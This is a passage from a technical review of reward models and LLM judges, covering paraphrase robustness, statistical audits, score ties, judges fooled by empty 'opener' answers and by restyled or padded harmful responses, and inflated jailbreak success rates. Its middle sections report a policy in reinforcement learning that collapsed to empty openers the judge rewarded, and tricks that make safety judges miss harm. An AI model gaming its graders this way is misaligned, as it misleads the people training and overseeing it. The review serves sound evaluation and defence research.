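Unlike the simpler loss, the regularised loss penalises disagreement between the original and the paraphrase much more heavily than an error they share. Suppose the human rating is 3 and the model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5. The simpler loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the regularised loss is 0.25 + 10 = 10.25. If the model gives both 3.5, the simpler loss is still 0.5, but the regularised loss drops to 0.25.

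The next table compares the three ways of training, with accuracy in per cent on RewardBench's original pairs and on the transformed ones:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard | Added paraphrases | Regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

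The regularised model has the smallest drop in accuracy in every row. On Chat Hard the drop shrinks from 16.6 points to 8.7, which the paper's abstract describes as reducing the degradation by roughly half. However, accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by only 3.6 points, while accuracy on the original pairs fell by 4.2, so more than half of the reduction comes from doing worse on the original pairs. With added paraphrases, nearly all of it does. On Safety the regularised model is less accurate than the standard one on both kinds of pair, even though its drop is smaller. Anyone comparing evaluators should therefore look first at accuracy on the transformed pairs, and only then at the size of the drop.

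The benefit carried over to transformations other than paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, the average drop for these fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. Oddly, the drop for paraphrases hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. This may be because Chat Hard pairs depend on details that a paraphrase can blur, leaving some transformed pairs without a clear winner. Wu and colleagues checked the machine-made rewrites by hand only on a small scale. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) rebuilds the benchmark with paraphrases by GPT-4o, so its results are not directly comparable with these.

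### Whether stability cost sensitivity

The regularised model lost between 1.7 and 5.7 points of accuracy on the original pairs in every part of RewardBench. Wu and colleagues argue that this accuracy is an unreliable measure of quality, because a model that had memorised the test would score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the transformed ones. A model that stops using a shortcut should also lose the accuracy it gained from that shortcut.

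The less favorable explanation is that the penalty taught the reward model to overlook real differences. A model can bring the penalty to zero by giving every response the same score, and setting α = 10 strongly encourages this. Where Llama's paraphrase changed a detail by mistake, the penalty also trained the reward model to ignore that detail.

The trade-off seems worthwhile on Chat and Reasoning, where accuracy on transformed pairs rose by more than accuracy on the original pairs fell. It looks doubtful on Chat Hard and bad on Safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety suffered because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit maths or code examples either, and Reasoning improved. Testing the standard and regularised models on near-identical pairs would show more directly whether regularisation reduces sensitivity, because changes in formatting couldn't mask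 the loss.

Research on image classifiers suggests that training a judge to ignore changes in wording could also make it miss changes in meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained to keep their answer under any sufficiently small change to the input. Human labellers confirmed that some small changes turned the input into something else, yet the classifiers kept their old answer. Defences against changing the answer when the input still showed the same thing made this error worse.

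This conflict comes from treating answers as the same whenever they differ only a little. A judge trained to ignore every one-word edit would fail in the same way, since one word can make an answer wrong. Training on paraphrases doesn't require this, because a good paraphrase changes many words without changing the facts. In practice, the conflict returns to the extent that the paraphrases are inaccurate or the penalty pushes all scores closer together.

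Evaluators' scores can also stay the same when they should change. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that the scores of reward models for reasoning hardly change when the question is missing, but change a lot when steps of the solution are missing. Stability is also distinct from accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language reward models on paraphrased instructions for the same recorded actions. It found that some models are accurate on average but change their verdict with the wording, while others are stable but consistently wrong.

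### Effects on the answers that users see

A regularised model that had lost much of its sensitivity should be worse at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to about 3,000 prompts, and also fine-tuned a language model on responses picked this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then compared the results, and those from the regularised model won more comparisons in every setting, up to 59% of them. Both reward models' picks beat the starting model's ordinary answers 60–80% of the time, so the choice between the two losses matters less than using a reward model at all.

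LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The regularised model won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, so the 52% result is indistinguishable from a draw. The judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so it might prefer answers picked by a reward model trained on its phrasing. Human graders or an unrelated judge could rule that out.

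### Testing whether a drop is more than chance

Accuracy changes only when a pair's order flips, so it misses cases where a reward model's confidence falls on every pair but its rankings stay the same. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure the change in confidence instead. For each pair, they compute the probability σ(margin) that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen response, for both the original and the altered text, and take the difference. They then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get an effect size.

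To test whether chance could explain the result, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference, many times over. If the alteration had no systematic effect, confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the real data would look much like the flipped versions. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of flipped versions and c is how many of them show a fall at least as strong as the real one. For example, an average fall of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.3. Over 100 pairs, the test statistic is then 0.3 × √100 = 3, which would rarely occur by chance. Because they run ten such tests on every model, they also apply a correction that limits the share of false alarms.

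Five of the paper's alterations affect the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, extra length or translation into another language. The paper reports that 21 of 26 reward models failed on the chat questions of RM-Bench, but its results table marks 22 models with at least one significant fall, including 15 with falls for both prompt and response alterations.

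Synonyms and translation lowered confidence the most. Each of the 22 models also had a significant fall on a test other than translation, so all of them would still show instability even if lower confidence is reasonable for a translated answer to an English question. A model that scores well on one set of style changes can still be unstable under others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did very well on RM-Bench's style changes, became more confident when responses got longer or gained Markdown, but its confidence fell with effect sizes of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation.

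Passing the audit is even less informative than failing it. A reward model that guesses would pass every time, because its confidence is already too low to fall. Starling-RM-34B, which got only 31% of LLMBar's largest adversarial group right, shows no significant fall in confidence. Neither does Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, yet on reWordBench, paraphrasing lowered that model's accuracy by 15 points and swapping letters lowered it by 17. The audit adds typos only to prompts, while reWordBench also adds them to responses, which may explain part of the contradiction.

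Effect size can also be misleading, because a fall of 0.01 on nearly every pair can have a larger effect size than an erratic fall of 0.1. This is a reason to fail a model only if the effect is both significant and above a tolerance set in advance, as Zang and colleagues do, and to check the average fall in plain probability as well.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts what happens in training. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each, one on clean prompts and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get. Each reward model's policies were also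 compared only with each other, so the test shows which reward models tolerate noisy training data. A poor reward model could do well on this test by producing two equally poor policies.

### LLM judges that disagree with themselves

A reward model gives the same text practically the same score every time, but an LLM judge often doesn't. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and then repeated the run with nothing changed. The temperature, which controls randomness in the output, was zero both times. The outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts, but most of these changes cancelled each other out, so the overall score moved by only about one point.

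Without a second run of the unchanged prompt, a tester who rephrased the instructions and saw a fifth of the outcomes change would wrongly blame the rephrasing. Instructions do have an effect beyond this noise. When a version of the prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of prompts whose outcomes changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns. *JudgeSense* also recommends using unchanged reruns as a baseline. Across its 25 judges, agreement between runs was lower on all four tasks when the request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged. The drop was 0.181 where judges gave ratings on an ordered scale, and at most 0.057 on the other tasks.

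Dev and colleagues found a similar contrast between types of verdict. Their judges were fairly stable when they answered yes or no about harmful content, but much less stable when they graded student essays from 1 to 6. A finer scale leaves more room for meaningless differences in scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of paraphrased essays, but its average error on the essay benchmark was only about a third of a grade, so many of the misses must have been small.

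### When equally good answers get different scores

A reward model's score can be any number, so it will almost never give two responses the same score, even if they are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this harms reinforcement learning. Specificity requires equally good answers to score within a tolerance of each other. This is broader than invariance to paraphrase, since two correct answers to the Wimbledon question can name different champions.

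Unstable scores do harm because of how training uses them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the update depends on how far each score is from the group's average, relative to the spread of scores. Even if all the responses are equally good, any differences in score push the policy towards some of them. When those differences follow a pattern, such as a slight preference for cautious wording, the policy learns it.

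A simple model shows that perfect accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each step adds the same amount to the score, and the reward model adds an error of up to half a step in either direction. A better response then always scores higher than a worse one. Let t be the tolerance, as a fraction of a step, and let every error in the range be equally likely. For responses one step apart, Viswanathan and colleagues derive

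discriminative ability = 1 − t²/2

specificity = t(2 − t)

Suppose scores that differ by no more than a tolerance t count as tied. With t = 0, the reward model separates every better response from a worse one but detects no ties. At t = 0.1, it separates 99.5% of unequal pairs (its discriminative ability) but detects only 19% of ties (its specificity). The average of these two measures is highest at t = 2/3, where it reaches 5/6. If there are only two levels of quality, a cut-off halfway between them does better than any tolerance. It gives all the good responses one score and all the bad ones another, so both measures reach 100%.

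The step size of a real reward model is unknown, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which score differences are too small to trust. They score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They treat the variation in scores as the model's uncertainty and use it to calculate the probability that the scores of any two responses to a prompt differ by less than a set amount. They group responses for which that probability is high enough and replace each response's score with its group's rank, a whole number. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it makes reinforcement learning about 15% slower.

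The table gives its effect on the part of RewardBench 2 in which questions have several right answers, in per cent:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with every right answer above every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
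| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Grouping Skywork V1's scores raises specificity by ten points but lowers sensitivity. On about a quarter of the prompts, at least one wrong answer now ties with a right one or beats it. Even the ten-point gain is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives the specificity of the grouped scores as 43.6%, barely above that of the original scores.

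The case for grouping scores therefore depends on the policies trained on them. In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs, 80% of which favored following instructions and 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the model's raw scores filled its answers with "possibly" and got worse at the task, while one trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance.

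Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping with four public reward models, three tests and two settings of the KL penalty. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as ties. In one of those ties, the result on maths problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2. It counts as a tie only because one of the three training runs failed, which made the standard deviation very large. The same failure occurred with raw scores, so it may have been bad luck, but three runs per setting are too few to show whether grouping makes such failures more common. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

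*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. It adds a term to the training loss that widens the gaps between similar scores, so that the policy can learn from slight advantages. The paper points out that this term has no effect when all the scores are equal, but a reward model seldom gives equally good answers equal scores. The paper also argues that random errors cancel out over many prompts. This is true of random errors, but not of a consistent preference such as the one for hedging, which the policy will learn faster if the gaps are wider. A developer can check for such a preference by scoring sets of equally good answers and testing whether length, hedging or some other feature predicts the higher score across prompts.

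## Empty and misleading answers that judges accept

A judge that can spot one wrong word in a fluent answer should easily reject an answer with no content. Researchers can test this by submitting a lone punctuation mark, or a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one, and counting how often the judge marks it correct. None of these answers is correct, so the share the judge accepts is its false positive rate.

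### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a reinforcement learning run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no, and each yes earned a reward. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the trained model diverged sharply from its starting version.

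Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same two-word introduction to reasoning, with no reasoning after it, and the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

A reference answer helped GPT-4 reject most of the wrong maths answers in Zheng and colleagues' test, but it didn't stop judges from accepting openers. The wrong answers in that test were full solutions, each with a result the judge could compare with the reference. With an opener, the judge has to notice that there is no result.

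### False positive rates across judges

Zhao and colleagues went on to test ten such responses. Four are blanks or punctuation marks, and six are openers, including one in four languages. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets: two general ones (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning) and three in maths, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through harder problems (MATH) to olympiad level (AIME). The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives false positive rates in per cent, averaged over the ten responses, with the highest rate for any one response on any one test set in the last column:

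| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
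| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

The last column matters most for training, because a policy needs to find only one response that the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, looks fairly safe on average but accepts one opener on 87% of AIME questions.

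Banning the known phrases wouldn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar to their three English openers and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. It accepted them on 5% to 26% of questions, depending on the test set. Two trivially different versions of one opener had acceptance rates of 7.6% and 36.6% on GSM8K.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. A newer audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), tests seven open judges on 14 types of empty or misleading response across 471 maths problems. Two of the judges reject nearly every type. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts essentially one of the 14 types, and xVerify-0.5B-I, a tiny model trained to check answers, accepts none of them on more than 0.4% of problems.

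Others still fail badly. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepts a single symbol on 63% of problems and an opener on 61%. Before its developers trained it as a verifier, the model accepted them on 13% and 37%, so the training made this weakness worse. The training also raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, so a test using only ordinary answers would rank it above the original model.

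The two audits' results also differ for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepted the same opener on 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' audit but on only 24% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' audit. Differences in the prompts and problems may explain the gap.

### Why a larger judge can be worse

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because it barely agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models also agreed well with GPT-4o, so they offered the best compromise.

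This pattern comes from one family of models. The two Llama judges differ much less, averaging 80.6% overall for the larger and 76.9% for the smaller. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 do far better than either.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, forgetting the response they were supposed to check. They had seen Claude 4 Sonnet do this occasionally. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. They also tried a more common remedy, in which the judge reasons step by step, gives five verdicts and goes with the majority. The table shows what each change did to the average false positive rate, in per cent:

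| Test set | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and votes | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and votes | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

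Removing the question from the judge's prompt nearly eliminated false positives in maths, as expected if the judge had been solving the problem. It did much less for the larger model on NaturalReasoning, where half the empty answers still passed. A judge also needs the question most when it is open-ended, because two differently worded answers may be equivalent only as answers to that question. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend removing the question only for maths. They tested only for false positives, so anyone adopting the shorter prompt should also check that the judge still accepts correct answers.

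If judges accept empty answers because they solve the problem themselves, they should do so most often on problems they can solve. Among the maths benchmarks, all four judges that Zhao and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning, two from Qwen and two from Llama, accepted empty answers most often on GSM8K and least often on AIME. o1 showed the same pattern, but Claude 4 Sonnet showed the reverse, which is awkward for this explanation because it is the model they had seen solving questions.

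### What reasoning and voting do

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning and voting don't reliably protect a judge, though their figures are slightly more encouraging. The overall average acceptance rate fell for three of the four judges, from 67% to 51% for the larger Qwen model, from 81% to 69% for the larger Llama and from 77% to 41% for the smaller Llama. It rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even the most improved judge still accepted some empty responses on nearly 80% of GSM8K questions, so none of the four would be safe to train against.

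The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so it can't separate their effects. Simple arithmetic shows why voting alone is a weak defence. If each verdict accepts an empty answer with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of five accepts it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.3, the majority vote is wrong with probability 0.16, so voting nearly halves the error. At p = 0.6, that probability is 0.68, so voting makes the error worse. Voting helps only when the judge errs less than half the time on the answer in question.

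These findings seem to contradict Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), whose *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that reasoning improves both accuracy and resistance to bias. They tested small Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason first, on the answer pairs in RewardBench. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 19 points in both the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, 3.5 in Safety and 1 in Chat, for less than twice the computation. When they added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers, reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from about 85% to 91%, averaged over six such tests.

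Both results can be true because the judges had different tasks. Jayarao and colleagues' judge compares two real answers, and reasoning helps it find which one contains the mistake. None of their tests includes an empty answer. Zhao and colleagues' judge sees one answer and has to notice that it is empty, and working through the maths may distract from that. The models also differ, since Qwen3 was trained to reason, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were prompted to think step by step. Zhao and colleagues' closest test of trained reasoning is o1, which had an overall false positive rate of 6.0%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. However, o1 still accepted one opener on 37% of GSM8K questions.

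Reasoning doesn't always help much, even when judges compare real answers. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models across three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing irrelevant considerations. On safety, Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with a written rubric, against 87.7% with reasoning.

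Reasoning in the answer can also mislead the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judgments of a final answer alone with judgments of the answer and the reasoning that led to it. All the judges accepted wrong answers more often after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, and weak judges became much more likely to accept answers in general. A reasoning judge that resists fixed phrases may still be fooled by a policy optimised against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool them.

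For maths, a simple safeguard is to have a program reject empty responses before the judge sees them. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules to recognise their 14 types of response. The rules count a response as empty only if it has no boxed answer and no real mathematical work. They matched all 6,123 labels in a collection of such responses and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. An attacker could evade the rules by putting an arbitrary number in a box, but the judge would then at least have a result to compare with the reference.

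### Teaching a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues' own remedy, Master-RM, is a judge trained on examples of openers. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, each with its question and reference answer. To this they added 20,000 negatives, made in three steps:

1. Draw 20,000 questions at random from the existing set.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step.
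3. Keep only the first sentence of the solution and label it NO.

A typical first sentence restates what the problem asks for. It is on topic and well written and could begin a perfect solution, but it doesn't answer the problem. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of their ten test responses appeared in the new data, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to predict the labels.

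The right baseline for the smaller one is Multi-sub RM, which has the same starting model and the original 160,000 examples but none of the new negatives. In the table, false positive rates are in per cent, agreement with people is Cohen's kappa on 500 responses, and VerifyBench is a public test of ordinary accuracy:

| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst case | Agreement with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
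|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 95.2 | 86.8 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came before the new negatives were added. Ordinary training as a verifier, together with a different prompt, cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which supplied the labels, itself accepts two thirds of the empty responses. Presumably it was labeling mostly real attempts at an answer, which it grades reliably.

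Adding 20,000 examples labeled NO removed most of Multi-sub RM's remaining errors. Nearly all of these errors were on NaturalReasoning, where its average error rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The judge's ordinary accuracy changed little, falling half a point on one version of VerifyBench and rising two points on the other, so the added examples don't seem to have made it too strict.

The results show that the training generalizes to other openers and to bare symbols, but these test responses closely resemble the training negatives. Zhao and colleagues didn't test phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, and leave these to future work. A developer who expects such phrases could make negatives in the same way, by keeping the last sentence of a solution and removing the result.

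### Harmful answers in a different style

Safety judges decide whether a response is harmful, usually without a reference response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways attackers can mislead these judges, including with instructions hidden in a response. Safety judges can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows what the story style did to four judges' errors, in per cent:

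| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 → 36 | 22 → 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 → 70 | 10 → 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 → 12 | 12 → 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4 → 2 | 12 → 18 |

Three of the judges became more lenient and one slightly stricter. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each miss adds two percentage points to a judge's miss rate. The HarmBench classifier went from 6 misses to 18, an increase too large to put down to chance. WildGuard went from 1 to 6, and five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% and changed the others little, and lists made hardly any difference.

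Deliberate changes caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful ones, although it had been the most accurate judge on the originals. LLaMA Guard missed 28%. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate stayed at 12%, but rose as high as 94% when the researchers appended a single, much longer harmless passage. Adding an explicit request to be judged safe caused at most one more miss for any judge.

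### How false alarms inflate an attack rate

Researchers who study jailbreaks rely on these judges to measure attack success, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Here a false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags as harmful. Let h be the true share of harmful responses, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. Then

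measured rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

On the original responses, the HarmBench classifier misses 12% of harmful responses (m = 0.12) and flags 22% of harmless ones (f = 0.22). At these rates, an attack that never worked would still score 22%. If an attack produced 100 harmful responses in 1,000 attempts, the classifier would flag 88 of them and 198 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured rate would be 28.6%, almost three times the true 10%.

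Only 88 of the 286 flagged responses are harmful, so the judge's precision is 31%. Multiplying the measured rate by the precision gives 8.8%, which is slightly below the true rate because it leaves out the 12 harmful responses that the judge missed.

The problem grows when an attack tries many times and needs to succeed only once. If the judge's mistakes are independent and it wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one success over 10,000 attempts against a model that never gave a harmful response.

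### Safety judges against human labels

Some attacks do make that many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. One of them, Best-of-N, repeats a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters. Because people couldn't label everything, the researchers used a judge called StrongREJECT to screen the responses, then collected human labels for 6,642 that it flagged as harmful.

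By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, so StrongREJECT's precision was 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which supports the counts.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was a little above 50%, with results depending on three things:

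- **The attack and the model.** The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Other attacks changed the order, so an error rate measured on one combination doesn't carry over to the next.
- **The size of the model under attack.** Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
- **The subject.** Accuracy varied widely between requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest to judge raised the average to 70%, though choosing requests by the judges' accuracy guarantees some improvement and narrows the range of harms in the test.

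Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful doesn't help much. For JailJudge, another of the four, the chance that a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B scored above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining judges doesn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too.

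These judges' near-random accuracy applies to borderline responses, not to everything a model writes. StrongREJECT had already accepted every response in the test, rightly or wrongly, so most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, were gone. The HarmBench classifier scored 83% on Eiras and colleagues' less selective sample. Borderline responses still matter most for measuring attacks, because they make up most of the claimed successes.

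Correcting for precision can change which attack looks strongest. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N has the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction may be too harsh on attacks that produce many flagged responses to the same request, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five responses and 92% with ten. Responses to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real figures are probably lower.

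The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Precision has to be estimated from human labels for each attack and model, because it varies so much between them. Labelling 100 flagged responses is enough for a rough correction, with a margin of error of about 9 points when precision is 30%.

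## Why near-identical pairs teach what ordinary pairs do not

Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by training it on rejected answers that read like the start of a good solution. The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why rejected responses that resemble good ones are also useful for training reward models. Under this loss, a reward model learns only from the differences between the two responses in a pair. In an ordinary pair, the better response is often also longer and better organised, and the data don't show which of these differences made it better. Near-identical pairs avoid this ambiguity because their responses differ in only one way.

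### What a single pair teaches

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Here φ is a list of numbers describing the response, such as its correctness, length and number of headings, and w holds the weight of each. One training step of size η on a single pair changes the weights by

change in w = η · (1 − σ(margin)) · ( φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected) )

Near-identical pairs are informative because a feature with the same value in both responses cancels out in the last bracket, leaving its weight unchanged. An ordinary pair changes the weight of every feature that differs, in proportion to the difference, whether or not that feature influenced the choice.

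The factor 1 − σ(margin) measures how wrong the model still is about the pair. It is 0.498 at a margin of 0.01, as in the one-word example about Schrödinger's cat, but 0.047 at a margin of 3. The model therefore learns little from pairs it already ranks with confidence.

This is a problem when the confidence comes from a shortcut. Suppose style has a weight of 0.5 and content has a weight of zero. If the chosen response is better by one unit of content and more elaborate by six units of style, the margin is 3, and a step of size 1 raises the content weight by only 0.047. If the responses have the same style, the margin is zero and the same step raises the content weight by 0.5, more than ten times as much.

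### A toy example with content and style

Take a reward model with just those two features, content and style, and start both weights at zero. In 80 of 100 training pairs, the chosen response is better in content by one unit and more elaborate by one unit, a difference of (1, 1). In the other 20 it is better in content but plainer, a difference of (1, −1). All margins start at zero, so the first factor is 0.5 for every pair. One step of size 1, averaged over the whole dataset, gives the weights

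0.5 × [ 0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1) ] = (0.5, 0.3)

Style gets more than half as much weight as content because it agreed with the label in 80% of the pairs, even though it never made a response better. A correct answer that is two style units plainer than a wrong one has a margin of 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the wrong answer scores higher.

Now replace half of the data with near-identical pairs that differ by (1, 0), and keep the four-to-one ratio in the rest. Content keeps its weight of 0.5, the weight of style falls to 0.15, and the plainer correct answer wins by 0.2. The table adds two other datasets for comparison:

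| Pairs differing by (1, 1) / (1, −1) / (1, 0) | Weights (content, style) | Margin of a correct answer two style units plainer | Margin of a correct answer two style units more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 / 0 | (0.5, 0.3) | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | (0.5, 0.15) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Near-identical pairs weaken the shortcut of preferring the more elaborate response, but do not remove it. Training on an even balance of elaborate and plain chosen responses does remove it. If the better response is always the plainer one, the model learns to prefer plainer responses instead.

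### Why longer training may not remove the shortcut

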